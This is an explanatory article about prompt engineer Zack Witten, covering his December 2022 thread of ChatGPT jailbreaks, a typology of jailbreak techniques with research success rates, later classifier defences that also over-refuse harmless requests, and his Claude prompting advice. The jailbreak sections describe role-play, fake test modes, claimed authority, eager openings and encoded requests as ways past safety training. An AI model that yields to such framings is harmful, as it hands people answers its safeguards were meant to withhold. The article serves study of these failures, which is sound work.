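# Zack Witten on jailbreaking chatbots and prompting Claude

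## Who Zack Witten is, and the ChatGPT jailbreaks of December 2022

Zack Witten is an AI researcher and prompt engineer who has worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Prompt engineers write and test instructions for chatbots. On 1 December 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Witten (@zswitten) started a thread on Twitter (now X) about ways to get around the chatbot's safety rules. By the summer of 2024 he was teaching software developers how to get reliable work from Claude.

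Jailbreaking and prompting both rely on the fact that the wording of a request can change what a chatbot does, sometimes in ways its makers never planned for. In 2022 Witten was publicising cases where this caused problems for ChatGPT's maker, and he later took a job at another company helping customers use it to get better results. His public record is therefore useful for studying both the failures of safety training and the craft of giving instructions, which people usually treat as separate subjects.

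### The basic terms

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it can then answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT and Claude are chatbots built on such models. The text a person gives the model is the prompt, which may contain instructions, examples and whole documents. In a chat, the model also works from the earlier messages. In *A new AI game*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) noticed that if he opened a conversation by bluntly asking ChatGPT for ideas for crimes, it became much harder to trick for the rest of that conversation, because it was still working from that first exchange. Once it had started to comply, the earlier messages made it easier to trick.

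Developers usually add a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. It can be as short as "You are a helpful assistant", which *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) used in its tests of OpenAI's models. Users don't normally see the system prompt, but in ChatGPT's first week some of them got the program to print what looked like its own. A blogger repeated the trick for *Testing ways to bypass ChatGPT's safety features*, a post of 5 December 2022. Asking for the text in two different ways produced identical wording, which is decent evidence that it was real. Telling ChatGPT that its web browsing was switched on also stopped it from declining to look things up. As a commenter pointed out, this didn't give it internet access. ChatGPT hallucinated the results, meaning that it made them up and presented them as fact.

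Safety training is meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. OpenAI relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare and score answers from early versions of the model, and the developer uses those scores to make the kind of answer they liked more likely. If the raters prefer a polite refusal to a recipe for napalm, polite refusals become more common. The method changes the model's tendencies rather than giving it a list of forbidden topics to check before it answers.

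A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give an answer its safety training was meant to prevent. Wei and colleagues define this in a way that can be measured, starting from a prompt *P* that asks for something the model has been trained to avoid. The attacker sends a modified prompt *P′* through the ordinary chat window and can't see the model's inner workings or change the system prompt. The attack succeeds if the reply is an on-topic answer to *P* and fails if the model refuses. They count a reply as unclear if it goes off topic, for instance by explaining bath bombs to someone who asked about bombs. They do not grade the answer for accuracy, so a December 2022 screenshot of ChatGPT giving useless instructions for a crime would still show a successful jailbreak.

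The word "jailbreaking" was new in this setting. Willison wrote on 4 December that he had "seen people refer to" the process by that name. He distinguished jailbreaking from prompt injection, in which an attacker hijacks an application that combines a developer's trusted instructions with text from another source. Learn Prompting's *Jailbreaking*, a page in an online guide, treats jailbreaking as one type of prompt injection. Willison's distinction is more helpful here because in most of the December examples a user was talking to ChatGPT directly and trying to change its answer, rather than hijacking an application.

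### Career

Witten's earlier published work was in computational biology. According to *Zack Witten*, a profile by the conference organiser AI Engineer, he and his brother Jacob built GRAMPA, an open-source dataset of antimicrobial peptides, which are short chains of amino acids that can stop bacteria from growing. The brothers combined laboratory measurements with neural networks that predicted whether a sequence would inhibit a species such as *E. coli*.

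Part of that project concerned testing, which matters a good deal for the rest of his career. Researchers normally train a model on one part of their data and score it on the rest. If the two parts contain close relatives of each other, the model can score well by recognising near-copies. AI Engineer credits Witten with an analysis of how such splits inflate apparent performance.

When Witten joined Anthropic is less clear, but he was there by 2024. That year he and a colleague gave a live workshop at the AI Engineer World's Fair, *Building with Anthropic's Claude* (Neuwirth and Witten, 2024). In July, Jared Zoneraich, who had attended the workshop, described him as a senior prompt engineer (*Prompt Engineering with Anthropic Claude*, 2024).

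He began there by helping individual customers fix their prompts, then moved to tools and teaching materials that anyone could use. Tyler Kennedy gives this account in *27 Prompt Engineering Tips from Expert Prompt Engineers at Anthropic*, a summary of a video roundtable that Witten recorded with three colleagues. AI Engineer's profile gives the same account and includes a prompt generator among the tools. Fortune (2025) later drew on the roundtable for an article on using AI at work. Another of the speakers, Alex Albert, had taken a similar route, running a website called Jailbreak Chat in 2023 before becoming a prompt engineer at Anthropic.

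AI Engineer also credits Witten with giving feedback on the constitution that Anthropic issued in January 2026 to set out how it wants Claude to behave. The profile is the only source for this, and it includes no details about what the feedback was or whether it changed the text.

### ChatGPT's first week

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free service on an ordinary web page. More than a million people signed up within five days, according to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whom Kevin Roose (2022) cites in *The brilliance and weirdness of ChatGPT*. Hundreds of screenshots of conversations went viral on Twitter. Many were jokes, and a good number showed the program answering questions it was supposed to refuse.

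OpenAI had more or less invited this. James Vincent's launch-week report for The Verge, *OpenAI's new chatbot can explain code and write sitcom scripts*, quoted a notice on the site in which the company said it wanted outside feedback to improve its systems "and make them safer". Vincent found that ChatGPT explained why it could not help when asked directly about planning a murder, but that a differently framed question about the same kind of subject could get an answer.

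The tricks that people found fall into a handful of types:

- **Role-play.** The user gives the model a part, such as a character in a film or one of two actors rehearsing a scene about a burglary. The forbidden information then arrives as a line of dialogue.
- **Fiction, verse and other changes of form.** The user asks for a story, a poem, a rap, a piece of computer code or a reply in internet baby-talk, with the forbidden content inside it.
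- **Claimed test modes.** The user announces that the model is in a special mode in which its usual restrictions do not apply. The best-known version went by the name "Filter Improvement Mode".
- **Requests for bad examples.** The user says that researchers need samples of how an unsafe AI would answer, so that they can make real ones safer.
- **Claimed authority.** The user poses as a system administrator or as a more advanced model, or insists that answering is the program's duty.
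- **Reminders.** After a refusal, the user calmly repeats what the two of them are supposed to be doing, and the model goes along with it.

The types overlap, and people combined them. One user, under the pretext of safety research, asked ChatGPT itself which kinds of prompt would defeat a model's guardrails. Its list included the evil character in a play and the claimed test mode. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*, a compilation by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, includes the exchange.

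None of this was fully reliable. Mowshowitz included a failed attempt in which the user claimed to need the facts for a novel, while Willison recommended a similar pretext, brainstorming what a novel's evil characters might do. The most systematic check from that week, *Testing ways to bypass ChatGPT's safety features*, tried the methods then in circulation on one request that ChatGPT refused when asked plainly, how to hotwire a car.

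Changing the form of a request worked inconsistently. A short command to switch modes worked on 4 December but failed a day later, when ChatGPT replied that it had no mode other than its default one. The longer "Filter Improvement Mode" text still worked. Telling ChatGPT to ignore its content filter worked only with several reminders, so the blogger credited the reminders. Another popular idea, confidently stating something false and waiting for a correction, seemed to add nothing, since a direct question on the same subject drew out as much detail or more.

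The test consisted of one person trying each trick a few times, on a program that OpenAI may have been changing as he went. A difference between Sunday's and Monday's results could be due to a patch or to chance. Still, the test distinguished methods that had some effect from those that only looked clever in a screenshot, which most posts that week did not try to do. By February 2023, Learn Prompting was reporting that older versions of ChatGPT had been more susceptible to these tricks. Roose and Willison already disagreed about whether developers could ever close such gaps completely. Roose expected later releases to do it, while Willison doubted that anyone could.

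### Witten's thread

The strongest evidence of Witten's part in the December 2022 jailbreaks is in the bibliography of Wei and colleagues, which lists a 2022 Twitter post by him under the title "Thread of known ChatGPT jailbreaks". They do not describe its contents. Twitter's post numbers encode the time of posting, and this one corresponds to about 18:15 UTC on 1 December 2022, roughly a day after ChatGPT went online.

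The word "known" in the thread's title suggests a collection that includes at least some of other people's work. The title alone isn't enough evidence to credit Witten with a particular trick, because several of the famous ones are credited to others. Learn Prompting credits five tricks from those days to specific Twitter users and gives the address of each post, so the posts can be put in order alongside Witten's.

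| Post | Credited to | Time (UTC), from the post number |
|---|---|---|
| Insisting that answering is the model's duty | @NickEMoran | 30 November, 23:48 |
| Two actors in a scene about a robbery | @m1guelpf | 1 December, 06:34 |
| User poses as a superior model | @alicemazzy | 1 December, 12:10 |
| "Thread of known ChatGPT jailbreaks" | Zack Witten | 1 December, 18:15 |
| Request presented as a research experiment | @haus_cole | 2 December, 04:55 |
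| User claims an administrator's powers | @samczsun | 2 December, 14:05 |

Three of the five tricks were public before Witten's post, so he could have been collecting them. The other two came later, so he could only have added them to the thread afterward. This order does not show that he included any of the five, or rule out that he found some tricks himself. But it makes it unlikely that he originated the role-play or claimed-authority types, which people were posting within hours of the release. The credits for these tricks are also uncertain, since a user who posts a screenshot may have copied the idea from someone else.

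Witten seems to have been early in making a list. Mowshowitz introduced his own compilation by saying that nobody else appeared to have gathered the methods yet. But it includes an example of ChatGPT "jailbreaking itself" that matches the @haus_cole post of 2 December, which went up more than ten hours after Witten's thread. With so many people posting at once, Witten's thread would have been easy to miss.

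It is not known how many people saw the thread. Roose, Vincent, Willison and Learn Prompting all describe the jailbreaks without mentioning Witten. Mowshowitz shows most of his examples as images with no name beside them, so Witten's could be among them. The jailbreaks in general were widely covered. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and failures involving AI, gathers eleven reports of users getting past ChatGPT's filters under *Incident 420*, from outlets that include Bloomberg, The Intercept and The Washington Post. These reports cover the jailbreaks as a whole, so they don't show how widely Witten's posts were read.

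Wei and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, cite the thread alongside magazine articles and blog posts as a sign of the attention that jailbreaks were getting. They add that people were finding and sharing many of the attacks "in a decentralized manner". This fits the post times, since within two days at least five users had posted different ways past the same safety training, and Witten had begun to keep a list.

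## What the jailbreaks showed about safety training

The tricks that Witten and others shared in December 2022 changed only the framing of a request, not the model. After a refusal, for example, a user could ask for the same facts as dialogue in a burglary scene. ChatGPT could already produce the forbidden answer, and OpenAI had trained it to refuse, but the new wording somehow drew out the answer without triggering the refusal.

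Part of the explanation is that refusing was one habit among several. Pretraining (the first stage, on ordinary text), instruction training and safety training all adjust the same network. The formula behind InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model on whose method GPT-4 was based, makes the compromise explicit. In simplified form, RLHF tries to maximise

*reward* − *β* × *drift* + *γ* × *text prediction*

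where *reward* is a score that stands in for human ratings, *drift* measures how far the model has moved from its earlier self, and *text prediction* is how well it still predicts ordinary text. The developer chooses the weights *β* and *γ*. A refusal that raters like therefore has to compete with the pull of everything the model learned before, and Wei and colleagues argue that this conflict would remain even if the developer carried out the training perfectly.

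### Two explanations

Wei and colleagues hypothesized two ways in which safety training fails. In one, which they call competing objectives, the jailbreak sets up a situation where the model can't refuse without breaking some other habit, such as following a harmless-looking instruction. A model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If an instruction gets the model to start its answer eagerly, a refusal is unlikely to come next, because people who agree warmly to something seldom decline it a moment later.

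Role-play and claimed test modes fit this explanation well. Both surround the request with detailed instructions that would be harmless on their own, and instruction training rewards the model for following them. Requests for "bad examples" work similarly, because the user presents the harmful answer as the helpful one.

The other explanation is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests and write answers in forms for which it has seen few or no examples of refusal. ChatGPT could write raps, computer code and internet baby-talk. If OpenAI's raters mostly saw plain questions in ordinary prose, the model may never have learned to refuse a question about hotwiring a car when it was written in verse.

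The sorting is loose, though. Wei and colleagues put style instructions under competing objectives, because a stock refusal doesn't fit the required style, and unusual output formats under mismatched generalization. A request for a poem could fit either category or both.

### The Berkeley experiment

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas by using them to build new attacks. They ran 30 methods, including a control that sent each request unaltered, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all from the spring of 2023. The main test used 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red teaming, the deliberate search for a system's faults. These requests made the test harder for the attacks because the companies had used similar examples to guide safety training. The researchers labelled the answers by hand.

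| What the attacker did | GPT-4 answered | Claude v1.3 answered |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the request unaltered | 3% | 0% |
| Asked for a poem | 12% | 12% |
| Dictated an eager opening | 22% | 0% |
| Ruled out the usual wording of a refusal | 25% | 16% |
| Encoded the request and asked for an encoded answer | 34% | 38% |
| Used a popular role-play prompt from Jailbreak Chat | 75% | 0% |
| Combined several techniques (best result for each model) | 94% | 84% |
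| Succeeded with at least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

Safety training worked almost perfectly on requests in plain words (first row). The poem jailbreak, popular in December 2022, got an answer to only four of 32 requests, far fewer than a page of screenshots would suggest.

The evidence for competing objectives comes from paired tests. When the researchers replaced the eager opening with a plain "Hello!", GPT-4's rate fell from 22% to 6%. When they reversed the rules against refusal wording to encourage apologies, the rate fell from 25% to zero. The content of the instructions mattered, and in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

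Mismatched generalization made the more capable model less safe when requests were encoded. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read these requests, and 91% of its replies to them were unclear. GPT-4 could read them and answered about a third, because it had gained an ability that its safety training did not cover. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models bigger would not fix the problem and might create new vulnerabilities.

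Anthropic seems to have trained this version of Claude specifically against harmful role-play. It refused every role-play attack, as well as a harmless request that the researchers had wrapped in the same role-play. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one other method worked. Training against known tricks can stop them completely and still leave the model open to a persistent attacker.

The strongest combinations also remained effective on 317 further requests that the researchers had not looked at while designing their attacks. At least one attack worked on 96% of these requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

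The "at least one of 28" figure applies only to an attacker who can keep trying without getting caught. Wei and colleagues could not see inside the models, so their evidence about causes is indirect, as they acknowledge. They also did not test the version of ChatGPT that Witten's thread was about, so their percentages don't show how often jailbreaks worked on it in December 2022.

Later researchers have kept both explanations but have not settled the question. According to *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025), the reasons safeguards fail are still not well understood, and the Berkeley account is a prominent hypothesis. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for mismatched generalization from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually. Princeton University's article *Why it’s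 so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* describes related research on the start of the answer. The researchers extended safety training beyond the first few tokens so that a model that has begun to comply can still stop. This would address the eager-opening problem directly but make the model somewhat less useful.

### The argument in December 2022

People first argued about what the jailbreaks meant before any of this research existed. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*, Mowshowitz wrote that if a system has a capability, someone will find a way to use it, and "no amount of output tuning will take that capability away." Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for warning that advanced AI could be catastrophic, thought OpenAI had probably believed it was taking serious precautions. But he thought it had nobody on staff who was really creative about breaking things, and people on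 the internet jailbroke ChatGPT within a day.

Paul Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, replied that this badly misread the situation. OpenAI had admitted in its launch material that the model would sometimes respond to harmful instructions, and the attacks weren't hard to find. He guessed that the company knew about them and released ChatGPT anyway. He considered that reasonable, since users could find the same information with a web search and gained very little by coaxing it out of the model in a poem. He also thought that hallucination was a much bigger problem than jailbreaking.

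Yudkowsky answered that anyone can claim afterwards to have expected something. OpenAI could have written down its predictions, or published cryptographic fingerprints of the attacks it knew about and revealed the attacks once other people had found them. This is a fair point, since without such a record nobody outside the company could tell how much it had foreseen. But Christiano has the stronger case on the narrower question of whether OpenAI expected failures at all. The launch notice shows that it expected some, and Anthropic's researchers had already described role-play attacks on their own model earlier in 2022. OpenAI may well have known about the kinds of attack and still underestimated how many there would be.

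Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed less on the technical question than they seemed to. Yudkowsky suspected that training adds narrow patches to a network more easily than it removes an ability the network uses in many places, though he said there was no way to check. Christiano agreed that suppressing particular topics was hard, because it requires expensive examples of people trying to get around the training. Either account would predict something like mismatched generalization.

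Mowshowitz's claim holds up well if it is about capabilities, since GPT-4 and Claude, even after safety training, could still produce every kind of answer that Wei and colleagues asked for. It is weaker as a claim that the approach was futile, because that depends on what OpenAI wanted. Training that stops nearly all plain requests helps keep ordinary users from stumbling into harmful answers, but it is much less useful for stopping a determined attacker.

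### What a collection of successes can prove

A single genuine screenshot proves that a failure exists. It refutes the claim that a chatbot cannot give a certain kind of answer, and ChatGPT's refusals in 2022 often included such claims. But it can't show how often the failure happens, because people post their successes and delete the rest.

If a trick works with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A trick that works 1% of the time has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts, and ChatGPT had far more than 500 users in its first week. A thread of known jailbreaks, like Witten's, is therefore good evidence of how varied the failures were but poor evidence of how often they happened.

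The blogger who retested the tricks on 5 December at least reported failures as well as successes. His attempts to make ChatGPT print its hidden instructions failed once in six tries. Six tries is a very small sample, but it gives a better idea of how often the trick worked than a screenshot can.

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) followed with a much larger collection of 6,387 prompts, which people had shared on Reddit, Discord and websites and in open datasets between 27 December 2022 and 7 May 2023. Of these, 666 were jailbreaks. That proportion, about one in ten, depends heavily on where the researchers looked, so it isn't a general rate. All 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat were jailbreaks, because the site was a collection made for probing chatbots' safeguards, according to AI Engineer's *Alex Albert*. Only 20 of the 3,385 prompts from AIPRM, a big library of everyday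 prompts, were jailbreaks.

The Reddit jailbreaks in the collection averaged about 502 tokens, against 179 for ordinary prompts, so the one-line tricks of the first week had given way to more elaborate prompts. Two prompts in the collection succeeded 99% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they had been online for over 100 days. No single technique did as well in the Berkeley tests, but the questions were different. Shen and colleagues took theirs from OpenAI's usage policy, which also restricted things like political lobbying and legal opinions, and giving a legal opinion is much less alarming than helping with a weapon.

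They also tested three external filters, which are separate programs that check what goes into or comes out of a model. The filters barely helped, lowering the success rate by 1.9 to 5.8 percentage points.

### Defences in 2025 and 2026

Filters have since become much better. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (February 2025) described a system that defends a model against universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. The classifiers are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block those they judge dangerous. The prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks by human testers, but it refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computing power. An updated version raised refusal rates by only 0.38% and needed a moderate amount of extra computing power. Anthropic reports that this version was similarly robust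 on synthetic tests, which are weaker evidence than thousands of hours of human attacks.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, Davies reported that the team had still found universal jailbreaks in every frontier model it tested, although finding them had become much harder. His standard was stricter than that of Wei and colleagues at Berkeley, who counted any on-topic answer. He was looking for a reusable recipe that reliably produces accurate and harmful information over many exchanges.

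By June 2026, concern about jailbreaks could take a model off the market. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, with classifiers meant to keep people from using its skill at finding software flaws to carry out attacks. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related, less restricted model, Mythos 5. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government's stated concern was that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

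The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read it, gives the fullest outside account in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Fable 5 refused when the researchers asked it to review code for security problems. When they asked it to fix the code instead, it did, and with several manual steps they turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs. This follows the pattern of December 2022, in which a model refuses a request and then does much the same work under another description. But Moussouris argues that it wasn't a bypass, because defenders find, fix and test flaws every day, and removing that ability would make the model worse at defence.

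In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the finding a potential narrow jailbreak and said it did not justify recalling a product. The company added that no tester had found a universal jailbreak and that probably no developer could achieve perfect resistance yet. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later acknowledged that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model the company tried, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

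This comparison matters more than the argument over the word "jailbreak", because if weaker models that anyone can use will do the same thing, the bypass helped an attacker very little. The evidence comes mostly from Anthropic, which has the most to lose, though Moussouris reached a similar view. CyberScoop also reported that dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the controls. The government's side is hard to assess because its order gave Anthropic no detailed technical case.

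The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company built the classifier to stop that technique, so the figure doesn't show how well Fable 5 would resist a new one. Willison (2026) wondered on his blog whether Anthropic had ever fully dealt with a family of attacks that researchers published in 2023. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, and Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in the way of defenders.

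In the Berkeley paper, Wei and colleagues argued that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a weaker filter will miss things that the model understands. Anthropic's classifiers are smaller than the model, yet at the end of June 2026 the company still knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It had partly made up for the classifiers' mistakes by setting them to block many requests that were probably innocent. So the prediction has not failed outright, but a filter that can't always tell a dangerous request from a safe one can still block most of the dangerous ones if the developer is willing to annoy a lot of legitimate users.

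Anthropic is drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many different tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The ChatGPT tricks of 2022 would score high for being easy to find and use, since anyone could copy them from Twitter. As Christiano pointed out at the time, they added little to what existing tools could do, so they would score low on that measure.

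## Witten's advice on prompting Claude, and the tools built from it

Witten treats a prompt as an explanation for a reader who knows nothing about the job. Although chatbots are sensitive to wording, he doesn't offer developers a stock of magic phrases. He expects the first draft of a prompt to fail in ways that nobody will notice until they run it.

### The 2024 roundtable

In September 2024, Anthropic posted the hour-long roundtable in which Witten and three colleagues discussed how they write prompts. Word.Studio's *Explore Prompt Engineering with Anthropic* lists the colleagues as Amanda Askell from alignment finetuning (further training that shapes how a model behaves), Alex Albert from developer relations and David Hershey from applied AI. According to Kennedy, Hershey's job was to help customers use models.

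According to *AI prompt engineering* (2024), a written summary of the video, the group sees prompting as clear communication combined with repeated experiments, and compares it to programming. Fortune quoted Hershey, not Witten, on why prompting is hard. Hershey said it was immensely difficult to "strip away all of the assumptions you have" and write down everything that Claude does not know.

The Decoder's *Anthropic experts share top tips for effective AI prompting* quotes Witten as saying that talking to a model is "very similar to talking to a person", so it takes clear instructions and all the relevant information. The quotation is much tidier than his transcribed speech at the workshop he gave that June, so it may be a paraphrase, but the idea fits what he did there. Hershey's remark explains why the advice is harder to follow than it sounds, since people leave out facts they know too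 well to notice.

### One prompt, revised on stage

For the workshop, Witten asked the audience to post prompts that weren't working, along with inputs that produced bad answers. He then tried to fix them live in the Anthropic Console, the company's website for developers. The first prompt came from an attendee named Gordie, who was building a chat agent to talk to patients about medication reviews. The prompt contained background information and eight numbered instructions, the seventh of which was to be concise.

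Witten started tidying the prompt immediately, but someone asked to see results from before and after the changes. He undid his edits and ran the original prompt on three questions a patient might ask: who the agent was, why the appointment was necessary, and whether it could happen tomorrow instead.

| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Long answers, and a reply that Claude had no scheduling information |
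| Tags around the background, instructions and patient's message; corrected numbering and line breaks | Still long, with the same reply about scheduling |
| A length of two to four sentences | Still too long, in Witten's view |
| One or two sentences, and never more than three | Answers of two, two and three sentences |

The word "concise" had failed because it doesn't specify a length. Witten pointed out that a concise book review could run to a page. He gave a range of sentences because he guessed that an exact number would be too constraining. The result was still longer than the single sentence Gordie had first asked for.

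On the scheduling problem, Gordie first said that the service was open 24 hours a day and that the agent should simply ask what time tomorrow would suit. He then explained that he had deliberately left the opening hours out of the prompt. Claude was therefore right to say it didn't know them, and Witten left that response alone.

Three questions are far too few for a reliable measurement, but the comparison was still useful. Witten's first edits, tags and tidy numbering, made no visible difference to the length of the answers, while a specific limit did. If the attendee hadn't asked for a baseline, the audience might well have credited all the edits with the change.

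Witten acknowledged that some of his evidence was weak. He corrected capitalization partly because he is "pretty obsessive about this stuff", and he said the evidence that it helps was largely anecdotal. He recommended an order for the parts of a prompt but told the audience to test it, along with everything else he had said.

### The reasons behind the techniques

Many prompts depend on qualities that are harder to define than a length limit. Another attendee, Charlie, wanted five to ten tweets about a long article, with no hashtags, no hyperbole and nothing "cringe". He found the first batch adequate but not engaging. Witten added an instruction to be engaging, and the next batch had more questions and exclamation marks. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the output is, made no difference that he could see.

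Witten thought the prompt was about as good as it could get without examples. He suggested having Claude write perhaps 100 tweets about one document, keeping the best seven, editing them where necessary, and adding the document and the tweets to the prompt. The developer could then repeat this with other documents. He said choosing examples was in some ways more important than everything else he had covered combined. An example can convey a tone that is hard to describe, and showing a bad tweet next to a good one about the same document makes the difference even clearer.

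Witten preferred one excellent, complete example to several shortened ones, but he saw a risk that Claude would fixate on details of that one document and carry them over to the next. He sketched the layout on stage without filling in real examples, so the workshop includes no before-and-after test of the advice he valued most.

The tags in Gordie's prompt were XML tags, which are labels in angle brackets that mark where a piece of text begins and ends. Prompts often mix instructions with material for the model to work on, and tags help it tell the two apart. Witten said that tags worked a little better than other formats because Claude's training data contained a lot of XML, but that clear separation mattered more than the notation. Anthropic later told developers that it had not trained Claude on any particular "best" tags, which is consistent with Witten's advice because it concerns the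 names of tags.

He also recommended putting documents above instructions, since Anthropic had found that Claude generally followed instructions more closely when they were near the end of the prompt.

#### Prefill and ordinary code

Some developers need output that another program can read, often in a format called JSON. Claude tended to begin with a friendly line such as "Here is the JSON", which the receiving program couldn't parse. An attendee named Dan had responded by repeating throughout his prompt that Claude should output only JSON.

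Witten deleted those rules, let Claude produce the unwanted line, and then moved that line into a prefill, which is opening text that the developer writes and the model continues. Claude then produced only the JSON, because the data was the likely continuation once the introduction was in place. Adding the opening bracket to the prefill made this even more reliable, but the developer's program then had to restore the bracket before reading the result. When Witten instead put the same words at the end of the user's instructions, Claude added a second opening bracket.

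The jailbreaks that made a chatbot start its reply eagerly had exploited the same dependence on opening words. Developers also used prefill to get around refusals, and Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists avoiding unnecessary ones among prefill's former uses.

Witten recommended ending the answer with a stop sequence, text that makes the system stop generating as soon as it appears. If Claude puts its JSON inside tags, the closing tag can serve as the stop sequence, so the customer doesn't pay for an unwanted explanation after the JSON. Anthropic's *Use XML tags* gave developers the same advice.

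Witten's general rule was that "falling back on code is better than relying on prompts." A few lines of code can check whether a reply is valid JSON, so he saw no reason to ask a model to judge it. For a prompt that made Claude switch between several fictional customers, he suggested writing a separate prompt for each customer and using code to choose between them. I find this the most useful idea in the workshop because it helps developers recognize when to stop working on the prompt.

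#### Evidence first, and few prohibitions

The last prompt of the day asked for a summary, and the attendee who wrote it said that Claude hallucinated. Witten's best trick for this was to have Claude pull out relevant quotations before writing the summary. The quotations then become part of the text Claude works from. The prompt's prefill started the summary straight away, which clashed with this approach, so he changed the prefill. Time ran out before the attendee could supply a document that caused the problem, so this fix also went untested.

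He gave a similar reason for having a model write out its analysis before grading a translation: the model does more computation before it gives a grade. An explanation written afterwards can't improve the grade, and Witten did not trust such explanations to be accurate, comparing them to the reasons people invent for things they have already done.

Witten advised using prohibitions sparingly. Repeatedly telling a model not to mention elephants may make it more likely to mention one. In the role-play prompt, Claude had begun an answer with "As Sam", which no real Sam would say. Witten then told Claude in the prompt that it didn't need to say much about its persona and should just stay in character, and the next answer was visibly better. He admitted that this instruction was partly negative, but he gave it only once and included what he wanted instead.

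### The metaprompt and the Console tools

Anthropic had already put much of this advice into a prompt that writes other prompts. Its *Metaprompt*, a notebook of runnable code published on 18 March 2024, was meant to solve the "blank page problem" of not knowing how to begin. The user describes a task and can also name the variables, the parts that will change each time. Claude then writes a prompt template with gaps for those variables, and the user can fill in the gaps and run the prompt.

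The metaprompt is long. It contains example tasks with good prompts for them, has Claude plan the structure before writing, and uses XML tags to separate the sections. Witten recommended the same methods for tweets and summaries.

The Decoder published a sample result for the task of creating a marketing strategy. Claude picked out three variables (the product description, the target audience and the company's goals) and wrote a five-step guide. A user could reuse the template for another product or in a different model, such as GPT-4.

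Anthropic's *Helper metaprompt (experimental)* suggests using the metaprompt to get started or to produce several versions for comparison. The notebook warns that the result may not be the best prompt for the task. The metaprompt is also intended only for a single question and answer, not for a chat agent like Gordie's. I think a bigger limitation is that it can't supply details the user forgot to mention. If Gordie had described his agent without its opening hours, even a well-organised prompt would have lacked them.

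On 20 May 2024 Anthropic added a prompt generator to the Console and announced it in *Generate better prompts in the developer console* (2024). Users could now describe a task on a web page instead of running a notebook. Anthropic aimed the tool at beginners and at experienced prompt writers who wanted to save time, and advised both to describe the task and the output they wanted in detail.

A later tool, the prompt improver, starts from an existing prompt. The user can add complaints about the current answers, such as summaries that are too basic for experts, and supply sample inputs with ideal outputs. Anthropic also offers a test case generator for people who have no examples yet. It creates inputs and collects Claude's answers, which the user edits and adds to the prompt, much as Witten had proposed doing by hand. Improved prompts produce longer, slower answers, so Anthropic recommends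 simpler ones where speed or cost matters.

Witten's part in building these tools is only partly documented. Kennedy and AI Engineer both connect him with prompt generation, but Anthropic published the metaprompt under its own name, so there isn't enough evidence to say he wrote it. His role in the prompt improver is unknown.

### The advice in 2026

Most of Witten's advice is still in Anthropic's current guidance, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, several generations after the ones he used on stage.

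| Witten's advice in 2024 | Anthropic's advice in 2026 |
|---|---|
| State exactly what you want | The same; if a colleague with little context would find the prompt confusing, Claude will too |
| Use a few well-chosen examples | The same for format, tone and structure, but not for teaching the newest models to use tools |
| Separate the parts with tags | The same |
| Put documents above instructions | The same for long documents |
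| Extract quotations first | The same for long documents |
| Go easy on prohibitions | Say what to do instead, or give the reason for the rule |
| Use prefill to control the format | Impossible on Claude 4.6 and later models |
| Put only a role in the system prompt | A role, and other instructions as well |

Prefill is the clearest example of Witten's advice that no longer works. Since Claude 4.6, a request that ends with a partly written answer returns an error. Anthropic says models now follow instructions well enough that most developers don't need prefill. For JSON, it recommends structured outputs, a feature that makes the answer follow a format the developer specifies. This replaces Witten's trick but fits his rule of using software for whatever software can do.

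To prevent unwanted introductions, Anthropic suggests telling Claude not to start with phrases like "Here is...". Witten had used prefill to avoid instructions of this kind. Such instructions may work now because the models are better at following them, though Anthropic still advises using code to remove the occasional introduction that remains.

The system prompt advice is also outdated, and Witten had doubts about it at the time. Attendees told him that Claude hallucinated more when they put instructions in the user's message. He replied that he had heard this from enough people that he could be wrong.

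#### When examples get in the way

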